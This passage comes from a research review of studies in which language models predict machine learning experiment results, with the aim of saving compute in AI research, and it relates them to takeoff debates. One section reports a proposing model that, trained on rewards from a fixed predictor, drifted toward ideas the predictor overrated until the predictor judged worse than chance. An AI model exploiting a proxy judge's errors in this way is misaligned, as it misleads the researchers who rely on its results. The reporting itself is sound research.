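Leaderboards reduce the problem because each team usually submits its own method and has reason to tune it well. But the entries that Mule and colleagues compare can come from teams with different models, data and budgets, so the better score may come from the team with more compute. A fair comparison would require running both methods again with the same resources, which would use the compute that a retrospective test saves.

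## Predicting the results of experiments before they are run

A test built from published papers leaves out most failures and includes any uneven tuning in those papers. Researchers can avoid both problems by running the experiments themselves and asking a model to predict each result in advance. Two studies did this in October 2026, and both had models predict the size of each change's effect rather than which of two ideas was better. Bansal and colleagues tested models without records of earlier experiments, while Wang and colleagues measured how much such records help.

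### Predicting 269 changes

Bansal and colleagues took eight old Kaggle competitions that are part of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning engineering. Entrants in these competitions train a model to predict something from data, such as a taxi fare or the breed of a dog in a photo. For each competition, the researchers chose a working solution that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard. An AI model proposed and implemented four changes to it, then two follow-up changes to each of the four new solutions, for 12 changes in all. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for all eight competitions, which produced 288 changes. The researchers dropped 19 because the run failed or a model returned no usable prediction, leaving 269.

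Five models then predicted the score after each change. They saw the task, the current code and its score, a description of the change and the edited lines of code. Because the competitions score on different scales, the researchers divided every actual and predicted score change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes in that competition.

One solution for recognising dog breeds fits a simple classifier to features from a pretrained image network, then uses that classifier as the starting point for further training. GPT-6 Astra was asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse, and it proposed penalising large weights in the starting classifier ten times as strongly. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1σ. Before the run, a researcher could have argued for either outcome, because a stronger penalty helps prevent overfitting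 when there are few photos of each breed but can also suppress useful detail.

Opus 5.5 was nevertheless the most accurate of the five models.

| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction | Actual change per extra 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
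| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

R² here is the squared correlation. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, for each extra 1σ of actual change, which shows whether the predictions are the right size. Every slope is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ.

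A laboratory deciding what to run knows the prediction but not the result, so it needs to know how much the actual result changes with the prediction. The last column shows this, calculated by dividing R² by the slope. Each extra 1σ that Opus 5.5 predicts goes with only about 0.8σ of actual change, so a laboratory should scale its predictions down. The model can still underestimate extreme results, because these usually have causes that nobody could have foreseen. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of only 0.49 when its predictions are plotted against actual results.

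Half the requests had been for harmful changes, and always predicting a worse score would have got the direction right about 57% of the time. A judge who knew only which kind of change the researchers had requested could have reached about 74%. The descriptions were not supposed to reveal this, so Opus 5.5's 82% suggests real skill, while Kimi K3's 69% is modestly better than always predicting a worse score. All five models did better once the researchers excluded changes smaller than 0.25σ, whose direction may depend on how the data happened to be split.

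### Uneven skill and the value of reasoning

Accuracy varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a table of numerical data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. With only about 34 changes per competition, a few with large effects can dominate these figures. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, for instance, Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known, which improved the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a gain of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 had predicted a loss. A known giver probably reveals that the request succeeded. Noticing this is useful, but it is a different skill from judging training methods.

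More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for the other two. The three strongest models also did worse without the edited code, and only Opus 5.5 benefited from seeing a description and sample of the data.

Using the same model to propose experiments and judge them would be risky if models favoured their own ideas. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared each model's optimism about its own proposals with the other models' optimism about the same proposals. The average difference was 0.01σ, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ.

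The problems were small, and every run was stopped after 15 minutes. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have read discussions of which methods work on them. In TasteVal, whose experiments come from AI researchers' own attempts at its tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' prediction error was halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the minimum error possible given the noise. Bansal and colleagues did not ask human experts to make the same predictions, so we can't tell from their study whether the models predict better or worse than researchers.

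### What a laboratory's own records add

Wang and colleagues, an Amazon-led team, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research environments. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each environment starts with a fixed model or system, recipe, compute budget and scoring method. Six involve pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for language models with 100 to 190 million parameters. Two involve later training, one in mathematics and one in coding, and the last involves making a finished model generate text faster.

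Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each new change would improve on the starting point, under three conditions:

- With no records, it saw only descriptions of the environment and the proposed change.
- With records from the same environment, it also saw earlier changes made there and their measured gains.
- With records from other environments, it saw changes and gains from elsewhere, but none from the environment it had to predict.

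The researchers put the records in the prompt and did no further training. The table gives rank correlations for the five environments where they tested records from the same environment. The nearest-neighbour method is a statistical baseline that finds the most similar past changes and uses their median gain as its prediction.

| Environment | Records supplied | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbour | Opus 5 with records |
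|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 100 million parameters | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training, 1.7 billion parameters | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Coding training, 7 billion parameters | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Faster text generation | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The simple method does well where the records contain many similar changes, so part of the benefit comes from looking up close precedents. Opus 5 learned more than that from the same records, especially in the coding environment, where it had only 34 records. That environment also has the largest model trained in the study, and prediction with records worked least well there.

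### Records from somewhere else

A laboratory starting on a new model has no records for it but may have many from older models. To test whether such records help, Wang and colleagues predicted the results of 71 changes in each of five small pretraining environments, using 244 records from the other four. They removed records of the same change and of near-duplicates. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them. It rose in all five environments, although in two of them the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

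Records from other environments can also lead to wrong predictions. Muon is a recent optimizer, an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Most records of Muon-like changes in the other environments showed gains, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted that a Muon variant would improve results in an environment called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus 5 predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

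A method that matches changes by similarity and ignores what they replace predicted poorly from the records in this case. Its correlation across all the changes in Nanochat was −0.17, while Opus 5 reached 0.71 with the same records. Language models therefore seem able to adjust for differences between environments, at least when the recipes are as closely related as these.

### Choosing three experiments from sixteen

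To test whether better rankings lead to better choices, Wang and colleagues split the test changes into groups of 16 and had each method choose three from each. They then measured the gap between the best change in the group and the best of the three chosen. On average, this gap was 58% smaller with records from the same environment than with no records.

For the five pretraining environments with records from elsewhere, the average gap was 0.0111 bits per byte for random choice, 0.0025 for Opus 5 without the records and 0.0012 for Opus 5 with them. Opus 5's general knowledge therefore removed more than three quarters of the random-choice gap, and the records removed about half of the rest.

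The last saving, 0.0013 bits per byte from records, is small compared with the noise in the experiments. Three training runs of the same standard recipe from different random starting values had scores with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte, depending on the environment. The saving can still be a real improvement on average, but a laboratory would struggle to notice it in any single choice.

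In the eight-round contest, records from the same environment raised the final best gain by 15.8%, and records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. The selector that began without records could learn from its own results after each round, which probably narrowed the differences. Wang and colleagues repeated the contest five times, but they used a single environment and drew candidates from one pool of 231, so the repeats overlap considerably.

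Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6, or 5% of the price of one typical experiment. The records of past experiments used for the predictions cost much more to produce. At the average rate for the 100-million-parameter environment, the 320 records behind the correlation of 0.90 took about 5,700 H100 hours, or $17,000 at the price the researchers assume. A company would have to pay this only if it had not already run those experiments.

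### Experience compared with a stronger model

The result most relevant to the dispute about takeoff comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared the effect of giving models records with the effect of greater intelligence. They tested 13 language models in the 100-million-parameter environment. The models' rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest model without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

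This supports the view that taste comes from experience, an effect that AI Futures Project's equations leave out. If it holds more widely, better general reasoning alone can't make an AI an excellent judge of experiments, because it also needs results from the kind of experiment it is judging.

The finding has limits. The model still mattered a great deal, since the gap between the worst and best models without records was larger than the improvement that records gave the best one. Even with identical records, some models learned much more than others. All 13 are existing models, so the comparison doesn't test how well a far more capable one would do without records. The contribution of reasoning also depends on the task. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, Opus 5.5's correlation rose by about 0.11 between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, compared with 0.04 for Opus 5 here.

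*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* reaches a similar conclusion from 682 real training runs, though with an easier task. The models saw the first fifth of each run and predicted the rest. Adding the complete curves of three related runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt reduced its error by 39% when the three were picked from 1,726 past runs. When they were picked from only 17, the reduction was about 10% and may have been due to chance. The larger collection helped because it was more likely to contain a close match. Letting the models use tools and work over many steps cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and made little difference.

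General knowledge was enough for one kind of question in that study. The researchers trained small models with and without a code change that freezes part of the network early in training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 named the better run in all 36 pairs from a description of the change, although its effect wasn't yet visible in the part of the run they saw. GPT-5.6 Sol also came close on the size of the harm, predicting 0.098 against a measured 0.116. All 36 pairs test the same change under different settings and random starts, so they show only that the models were right about one change. Predictions were much less accurate for reinforcement learning, where the curves are noisy, and no method reliably spotted runs that were going to fail.

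A fairly small number of experiments can support many predictions. In the coding environment, 34 experiment records raised Opus 5's rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.62 on 115 new changes. A large company has thousands of records, so judgment that depends on experience might still replace many runs.

### Predictions go stale when a laboratory acts on them

Research agents can already use predictions to screen candidates, as *MLE-World* (2026) does with a predictor trained on past program runs. But a system that keeps choosing what a predictor rates highly also selects for candidates the predictor overrates.

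In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, a follow-up study, Lin, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trained a model to propose better training recipes. They estimated that running every proposal would take over a million GPU-hours, so they rewarded the model according to gains predicted by GPT-6 Sol, which had records of 100 real experiments in its prompt. In a version where those records never changed, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early in the proposing model's training, but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing.

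The cause was a shift in the proposals. For example, the predictor expected a certain optimizer change in Nanochat to help, but it did substantial harm. The training rewarded this mistake, and by the halfway point 79% of the proposals for Nanochat's training used the idea, up from 30%. So a language model can misjudge an optimizer change in Nanochat, as the nearest-neighbour method did with Muon.

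In the main version, Lin and colleagues periodically ran some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its records. After the first update, the share of the harmful optimizer idea fell to 8%. The predictor's final accuracy was 61%. Between two later checkpoints, 69 additional experiments were enough for the predictor to evaluate more than 14,000 proposals. In real runs, the trained model's proposals did better than GPT-6 Sol's, even when GPT-6 Sol had 300 records to learn from.

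Based on these results, a laboratory can learn from far more ideas than it runs, but it must still run experiments and should choose some to expose the predictor's errors. The estimates of runs saved, which are based on pairwise accuracy, assume that accuracy stays the same as a laboratory acts on the predictions, but that assumption failed badly with fixed records.

Records that improve predictions may also do little to improve proposals. When Lin and colleagues tested an unfamiliar family of models, giving GPT-6 Sol records from other families raised the average gain from its ideas from 0.0202 to only 0.0216 bits per byte.

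### From small experiments to frontier runs

Almost all this evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. One of the larger experiments that Lin and colleagues describe trains a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial model that uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam's pretraining used about 140,000 times as much compute as that experiment, based on a rough estimate that multiplies parameters by tokens.

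Experiments support Sholto Douglas's warning that changes that help at small scales can hurt at larger ones. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares how many times to repeat training text when it is scarce. On Wikipedia-derived data, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 was clearly better. Even a perfect prediction of the smaller model's results would therefore have led to the wrong choice for a model little more than twice its size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) also finds reversals as model size changes, in about 240 runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

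Other gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers and finds that the training speedup from the best alternatives to AdamW, the usual choice, shrank to only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The optimizers' rankings also often changed during a run, so stopping a run early because it is behind is risky.

The most valuable changes may look unimpressive at first. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which changes made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolating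 to the amount of compute researchers used in 2017, they estimate a gap of about 77 times.

A second change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the old and new rules were about equally efficient in the range where researchers had tested the old one and differed only in larger runs, so small experiments would have given a laboratory little reason to switch. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the paper reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, though that share depends on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, a judge trained on small experiments would rank minor improvements well but undervalue the changes that mattered most.

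Better experimental design can make small runs more informative. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses over 20,000 runs to test whether the training data that works best for small models also works best for larger ones. With standard settings, the two often produced different rankings of the datasets. Greatly reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, raised the rank correlation between small and large models above 0.92.

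Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 improvements that together made training 11% faster on a larger model. That model was still fairly small, so the result only shows that gains can carry over to a modestly larger model.

The accuracy lost in moving from small runs to large ones depends on how well small-run results predict large-run results. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.9 with small-run results, as Opus 5's did in its best environment, and small-run results correlate at 0.92 with large-run results. If the predictions are related to the large-run results only through the small-run results, they correlate with the large-run results at 0.9 × 0.92, or 0.83. In the selection model, the top-ranked of 16 ideas would then replace eight or nine large runs of randomly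 chosen ideas, compared with about eleven if no accuracy were lost. If small-run and large-run results correlated at only 0.5, the predictions would correlate with large-run results at 0.45, and the top-ranked idea would replace about three runs.

The first of these correlations is now measurable for small models, while the second varies with the type of change. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that forecasts from small models work best for pretraining loss, and that several studies found these forecasts hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. A new data mix is one of the changes laboratories most often want to test. A language model might partly compensate by using what it has read about how changes affect larger models, but the studies by Bansal, Wang and their colleagues didn't test this.

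The gap in scale could matter less in a takeoff with fixed compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found many methods that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger models. An AI improving itself on a fixed supply of chips might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Its experiments would then be closer in size to the runs it was trying to improve, so predictions learned from small experiments would be more useful.

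## Research agents that predict some runs instead of executing them

Several groups have built predictors into research agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise machine learning programs on their own. Agents with a predictor usually got further or used less compute than agents without one. But in the one study that separated the causes, most of the benefit came from avoiding programs that would crash, not from recognising the better idea.

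### From candidate to result

An ordinary agent drafts a few solutions to a task, runs each one and reads the score or the error message. It then changes a promising program and runs the new version, so every idea costs a run. A predictor changes the loop as follows:

1. The agent writes several candidate programs instead of one.
2. The predictor reads the code and estimates each result, or says which of two candidates will do better.
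3. The agent selects a candidate that looks promising, or one whose result is uncertain enough to be worth finding out.
4. It runs that candidate. Some agents skip this run if the prediction seems reliable, and treat the predicted result as real.
5. The agent adds the result to its history and uses it to decide what to change next.

The eight-round contest by Wang and colleagues was a simple version of this loop without any skipping.

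### Running one candidate out of fifteen

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested an agent on 20 tasks from published machine learning papers, with 24 hours on one GPU for each attempt. A score of 1 matches the best published result, and 0 matches the worst result any agent had produced. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidates, and a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, using earlier programs and their scores as context. The same model wrote and judged the candidates, so a stronger judge can't explain any improvement. The baseline agent chose at random.

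The judge raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. A second version ran pilot experiments of up to five minutes before choosing, and scored 0.729. The pilots used up part of the 24 hours, so this version started slowly and overtook the first later. Both versions reached the baseline's final score in about 15 hours. The evidence that they beat the baseline is fairly weak, since a random run of either version did better than a random baseline run about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals start barely above 50%.

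Foster and colleagues also measured how well the agent would do with a perfect judge. They ran all 15 candidates at each step, kept the one with the best validation score and counted only that run toward the agent's total. This agent scored 0.748, which is 0.064 above random choice. The judge without pilots achieved about 42% of that improvement and the one with pilots about 70%. Even perfect ranking helped only modestly because the agent could still choose only among its own ideas, one step at a time.

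In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs, three frontier models picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time without pilots. Accuracy rose to 79% with five-minute pilots and 84% with four-hour pilots. Pilots on the full dataset were more informative than pilots on a sample. Pilots that left out the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation were less informative, because the tasks often depended on those details.

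In the selection model, 67% accuracy makes one pick from 15 candidates worth about three random runs, but the agent reached the baseline's score only 1.6 times as fast. The accuracy figures come from stronger models than the one the agent uses and from a test that left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which may explain part of the gap.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a larger speedup from a less accurate judge in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* They collected 18,438 pairs of solutions to machine learning problems. Language models given a checked analysis of the data picked the better solution in each pair 61.5% of the time. The paper's agent, which predicts first and then verifies by running code, converged six times as fast as agents that run everything, and its results were 6% better.

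At that accuracy, one pick would be worth about two random runs when there are 16 candidates, or five when there are 1,000, so accuracy alone can't explain the sixfold speedup. The models' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, which would help an agent that acts only on confident predictions. Speed of convergence also depends on where each agent's performance levels off, so the sixfold figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.6.

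### Skipping the run altogether

The agents in *MLE-World* sometimes continue from a predicted result without running the program. The predictor is a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on records of 497,056 program runs. It reads a program, the available software, a description of the data and the time limit, then predicts what the program would print, including training logs, error messages and the validation score. It first predicts which type of error will occur, if any, and the probability it assigns to this answer serves as its confidence.

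The developers tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 Kaggle tasks that it had trained on.

| Correct predictions | Trained predictor | Best untrained model | Copying the most similar past run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output | 77.9% | 41.1% | 28.0% |
| Type of error, or none | 86.4% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
| Validation score, within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.6% |

Copying predicts validation scores well because programs for the same task often score similarly. The trained predictor did worst on programs that ran out of time, for which it predicted the printed output correctly in 46% of cases. On three tasks left out of its training, it predicted the output correctly 53% of the time, compared with 42% for the best untrained model. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from training on the same tasks it is tested on.

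Each search lasted 12 hours, and the score was the average percentile on the competition leaderboards. The baseline agent, which ran every program, scored 45.4. The developers tried five ways of using the predictions to choose or improve candidates, and these scored between 47.1 and 52.1 without skipping any runs.

They then added a confidence gate, which let the agent use the predicted output instead of running the program if the confidence was above a threshold. The agent still ran every program whose predicted score was a new best, and it submitted the program with the best real score. In a test on past programs, the threshold for apparently successful programs was low enough to skip 99.6% of their running time, so the agent probably ran such programs mainly when their predicted score was a new best.

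The best gated agent scored 55.4, which is 22.1% higher than the baseline, and spent 5.7 hours running programs instead of 9.9. It wrote up to four versions of a program, revising each one in response to the predicted output of the last. The other four gated agents scored between 48.3 and 52.9. The scores are noisy because each task had only three searches. Gating added 4.1 points to the best agent's score, with a standard error of 6.4. The saving in execution time is much better established, since gating cut execution time by 30% to 40% for all five methods.

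Confidence contributed less than these figures suggest. In an eight-hour comparison, an agent that used its confidence in its predictions to decide which runs to skip scored 47.2, and one that skipped half of its optional runs at random scored 47.4. Using confidence didn't improve the score, but it cut the time spent running programs from 5.5 hours to 4.5.

Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding what to explore. When the agent was improving a working program, scoring candidates higher if their predictions were less certain raised its average percentile from 38.6 to 45.4. The standard errors are 3.5 and 2.4, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that a laboratory should run the experiments it can learn from.

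### Catching bugs or recognising good ideas

*MLE-World* separates these two abilities in one experiment. It had the agent write four candidate programs at each of 153 points from recorded searches, then ran them all to compare different ways of choosing among the same four programs.

| Way of choosing | Average percentile | Valid results |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.9 | 26.1% |
| At random among programs predicted to work | 16.4 | 41.9% |
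| Highest predicted score among those | 17.1 | 42.5% |
| Best real validation score | 19.8 | 47.1% |

Most of the predictor's benefit came from screening out programs that would fail, which added 5.5 points. Ranking the rest by predicted score added only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.8.

Catching bugs saves compute, but Kokotajlo and Lifland already include that saving in the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder, before any improvement in taste, so crediting it to better judgment would count it twice. The saving should also shrink as agents become better programmers. A small 9-billion-parameter model wrote the programs here, and 84% of the baseline agent's runs crashed in the eight-hour searches.

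The results from Foster and colleagues may partly reflect the same effect. Their judge was more accurate when its reasoning mentioned whether the code was correct, although it was also more accurate when it cited evidence from earlier runs.

### Learning from predicted results

Predictions can also replace runs during an agent's training. In reinforcement learning, chips can generate many attempts at once, but each finished program needs its own machine time, so running the programs uses most of the resources.

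In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained two agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on Kaggle competitions. A copy of the same model without this training predicted the scores, so the agents couldn't learn from a stronger model. The table gives the training cost and the average leaderboard percentile on new tasks from two benchmarks.

| Agent | Source of scores in training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
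|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4 billion | Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| 4 billion | Corrected predictions and some real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9 billion | Real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| 9 billion | Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9 billion | Corrected predictions and some real runs | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Predictions alone cut the cost by about 70% but produced worse agents. To explain why, Yang and colleagues split each predicted score into three parts:

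predicted score = real score + bias + noise

Noise is random error that averages out over many predictions, while bias is a consistent error, such as overrating a certain kind of program. They prove, under standard assumptions, that after *T* training steps the agent's expected distance from the best achievable score is at most

ε(*T*) + O(*B*²) + O(σ²)

Here *B* is the largest bias and σ is the spread of the noise. More training shrinks the first term, and smaller training steps reduce the effect of the noise, but neither reduces the bias term. An agent that trains only on biased predictions can therefore stay below the best achievable score no matter how long it trains.

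To correct the predicted scores, Yang and colleagues use real runs for about 10% of the groups of attempts. They use these groups to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into estimates of real ones, and they update the curve throughout training. They also give the real runs more weight when the converted predictions become less accurate. Mixing in the real runs without any correction produced agents that did worse than those trained entirely on real runs.

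The corrected agents did slightly better than those trained on real runs. This might be because combining two noisy sources can reduce the overall noise, but only one agent was trained per setting, so luck in training could also explain a difference of one to three points. It is safer to conclude that the method matched full training with about 30% of the compute.

### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

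An agent guided by predictions tends to pick candidates that the predictor overrates. If the agent chooses once from a fixed list, this leads to one disappointing run, but training rewards the agent for writing more candidates that the predictor overrates.

Lin and colleagues tested for this most directly, and their predictor's accuracy fell below chance when its records stayed fixed. Later proposals might have been harder to judge, so they took one set of late proposals from the version with updated records and had the predictor judge it with both the updated and the original records. It was right about 61% of pairs with the updated records and 46% with the original ones, so outdated evidence explains much of the decline.

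The choice of experiments for updating the records also mattered. When Lin and colleagues ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest, the trained model's ideas improved small language models by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte, compared with 0.0108 when they ran the same number of randomly chosen proposals. Training is about to reinforce the highly rated proposals, so testing them catches the most damaging errors early. Random testing can miss those errors, though it may measure the predictor's overall accuracy more fairly.

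The conversion curve in the other training study can't correct every error of this kind. The curve never falls, so it can change the size of a predicted advantage but can't reverse the order of two candidates. If a predictor ranks a harmful change above a useful one, only the rewards from real runs push the agent toward the useful one. Lin and colleagues add the failed experiment to the predictor's records, which can change the ranking.

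Agents that use predictions only during a search have simpler protection against prediction errors. Foster and colleagues run every selected candidate and show its real score to the judge in later comparisons. *MLE-World* doesn't update its predictor, but it runs every candidate predicted to be a new best, which exposes the worst overestimates. *MLE-World* acknowledges that prediction errors can still misdirect the search, and that tests on past programs don't fully reflect the predictions an agent encounters while searching. All of these systems still rely on real runs, which fits Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that predictions can help prioritise ideas but can't yet replace experiments.

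### What the savings measure

The studies report savings in different units, so their headline figures can't go on one scale.

| Study | What the saving measures | Without predictions | With predictions | Change in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Hours on one GPU to reach the baseline's final score | 24 | 14.9, or 15.5 with pilots | 0.684 to 0.711, or 0.729 with pilots |
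| Zheng and colleagues | Speed of convergence | 1 | 6 | 6% higher |
| *MLE-World*, best agent | Hours spent running programs in a 12-hour search | 9.9 | 5.7 | 45.4 to 55.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, larger agent | GPU-hours to train the agent | 1,174 | 349 | 18.8 to 21.6 on MLE-Dojo |
| Lin and colleagues | Cost of experiments and predictions | $60,000 | $40,100 | Average gain of 0.0062 to 0.0171 bits per byte |

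The first row shows a saving in elapsed time that excludes the judge's computation. Including that computation, which took 0.66 hours per search, lowers the score without pilots only from 0.711 to 0.708. In *MLE-World*, the search lasts 12 hours either way, but the agent spends less of that time running programs and more writing and comparing them.

The last row compares a smaller model trained using 200 experiments with a baseline of GPT-6 Sol with 300 experiments in its prompt. Experiments and predictions took 343 hours with the smaller model and 510 with the baseline. Training the smaller model brings its total cost to $56,100 and reduces the saving from 33% to about 6%. Its ideas were still nearly three times as good on average, so in this case the better ideas matter more than the money saved.

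Building a predictor can also take far more computing time than a single search saves. Training the one in *MLE-World* took about 340 GPU-hours, not counting the half a million program runs it learned from. Those runs took roughly 23,000 hours if each lasted just under three minutes, as the baseline agent's did. The best agent saves 4.3 hours of execution per search, so a laboratory without existing logs would need more than 5,000 searches to recover that time.

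## Models against human experts on the same compute budget

The agents with predictors competed only against agents without them, and much of their advantage came from avoiding programs that would crash. Those comparisons don't show whether a model's judgment can replace experiments that a good human researcher would need to run. Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research designed TasteVal to test this by giving models and people the same problems, chip and programmer. In their October 2026 results, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts to reach the same scores, although the estimate is very uncertain.

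### One programmer for everyone

TasteVal has eight open-ended problems from AI development, such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning a model or making one resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours on each and keep them secret so that no model can learn the solutions from the internet.

They published the instructions for a task they decided not to use. Contestants get about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and use it to build the best 500-million-token training set they can for a small language model. A fixed program trains the model, and the score is the model's average error on clean text, with all nine languages weighted equally. The raw text includes 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so contestants have to decide, for instance, how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter it.

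The contestant, called the Researcher, can be a model or a person. It describes an experiment in words. A separate AI system, the Coder, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results without interpreting them. In an example based on the unused task, the Researcher first asks for a training set with equal amounts of unfiltered text in each language. The result is the baseline for later selections.

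Every person and model works with the same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't win by writing fewer programs that crash. The Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. To keep research and coding separate, a second AI system rejects experiment descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and a third rejects reports that suggest what to try next.

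Each attempt ends when the chip has been busy for 40 hours or when 120 hours have passed, whichever comes first. Thinking, reading and searching the web don't use up the 40 hours. Contestants see their scores on a validation set and choose one submission as official. Their final result is that submission's score on a hidden test set.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had research experience in their task's field and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each of 20 models made six attempts per task, and its result is the average of all its attempts.

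### How the compute multiplier works

Suppose the best expert uses all 40 hours of compute to reach their final score, and a model reaches the same score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is then 40/20, or 2.

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse. They count the whole budget for the worse attempt and only the hours needed to first reach that score for the better one. If a model finishes a 40-hour budget with a score the expert reached in four hours, its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1. They then take the geometric mean over attempts and tasks, so a multiplier of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1.

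Direct comparison works badly for models that are much weaker or much stronger than the experts. If two models both finish with scores below the expert's first submission, they get the same multiplier, however different their scores are. If a model passes the expert's best score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it got there, not on how far it went past that score.

Jaffe and Sherburn use three references: GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, assigning the experts the release date of Opus 4.8. To put all the results on the experts' scale, they use models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring references.

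For example, suppose one such model has a multiplier of 2 against GPT-4 and 0.1 against the experts. The experts are then 20 times as efficient as GPT-4 (2/0.1). An early model with a multiplier of 1.4 against GPT-4 would have a multiplier of 0.07 against the experts (1.4/20).

This chain assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. It affects the headline result because the closest reference to Opus 5.5 is Opus 5, so Opus 5.5's multiplier combines its lead over Opus 5 with an estimate of how Opus 5 compares with the experts. But the chain has little effect on the estimated speed of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead compared every model directly with the experts, the recent doubling time was still between 2.5 and 3 months.

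### Faster progress since December 2025

The table gives results for 10 of the 20 models. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution and 1 matches the best expert.

| Contestant | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
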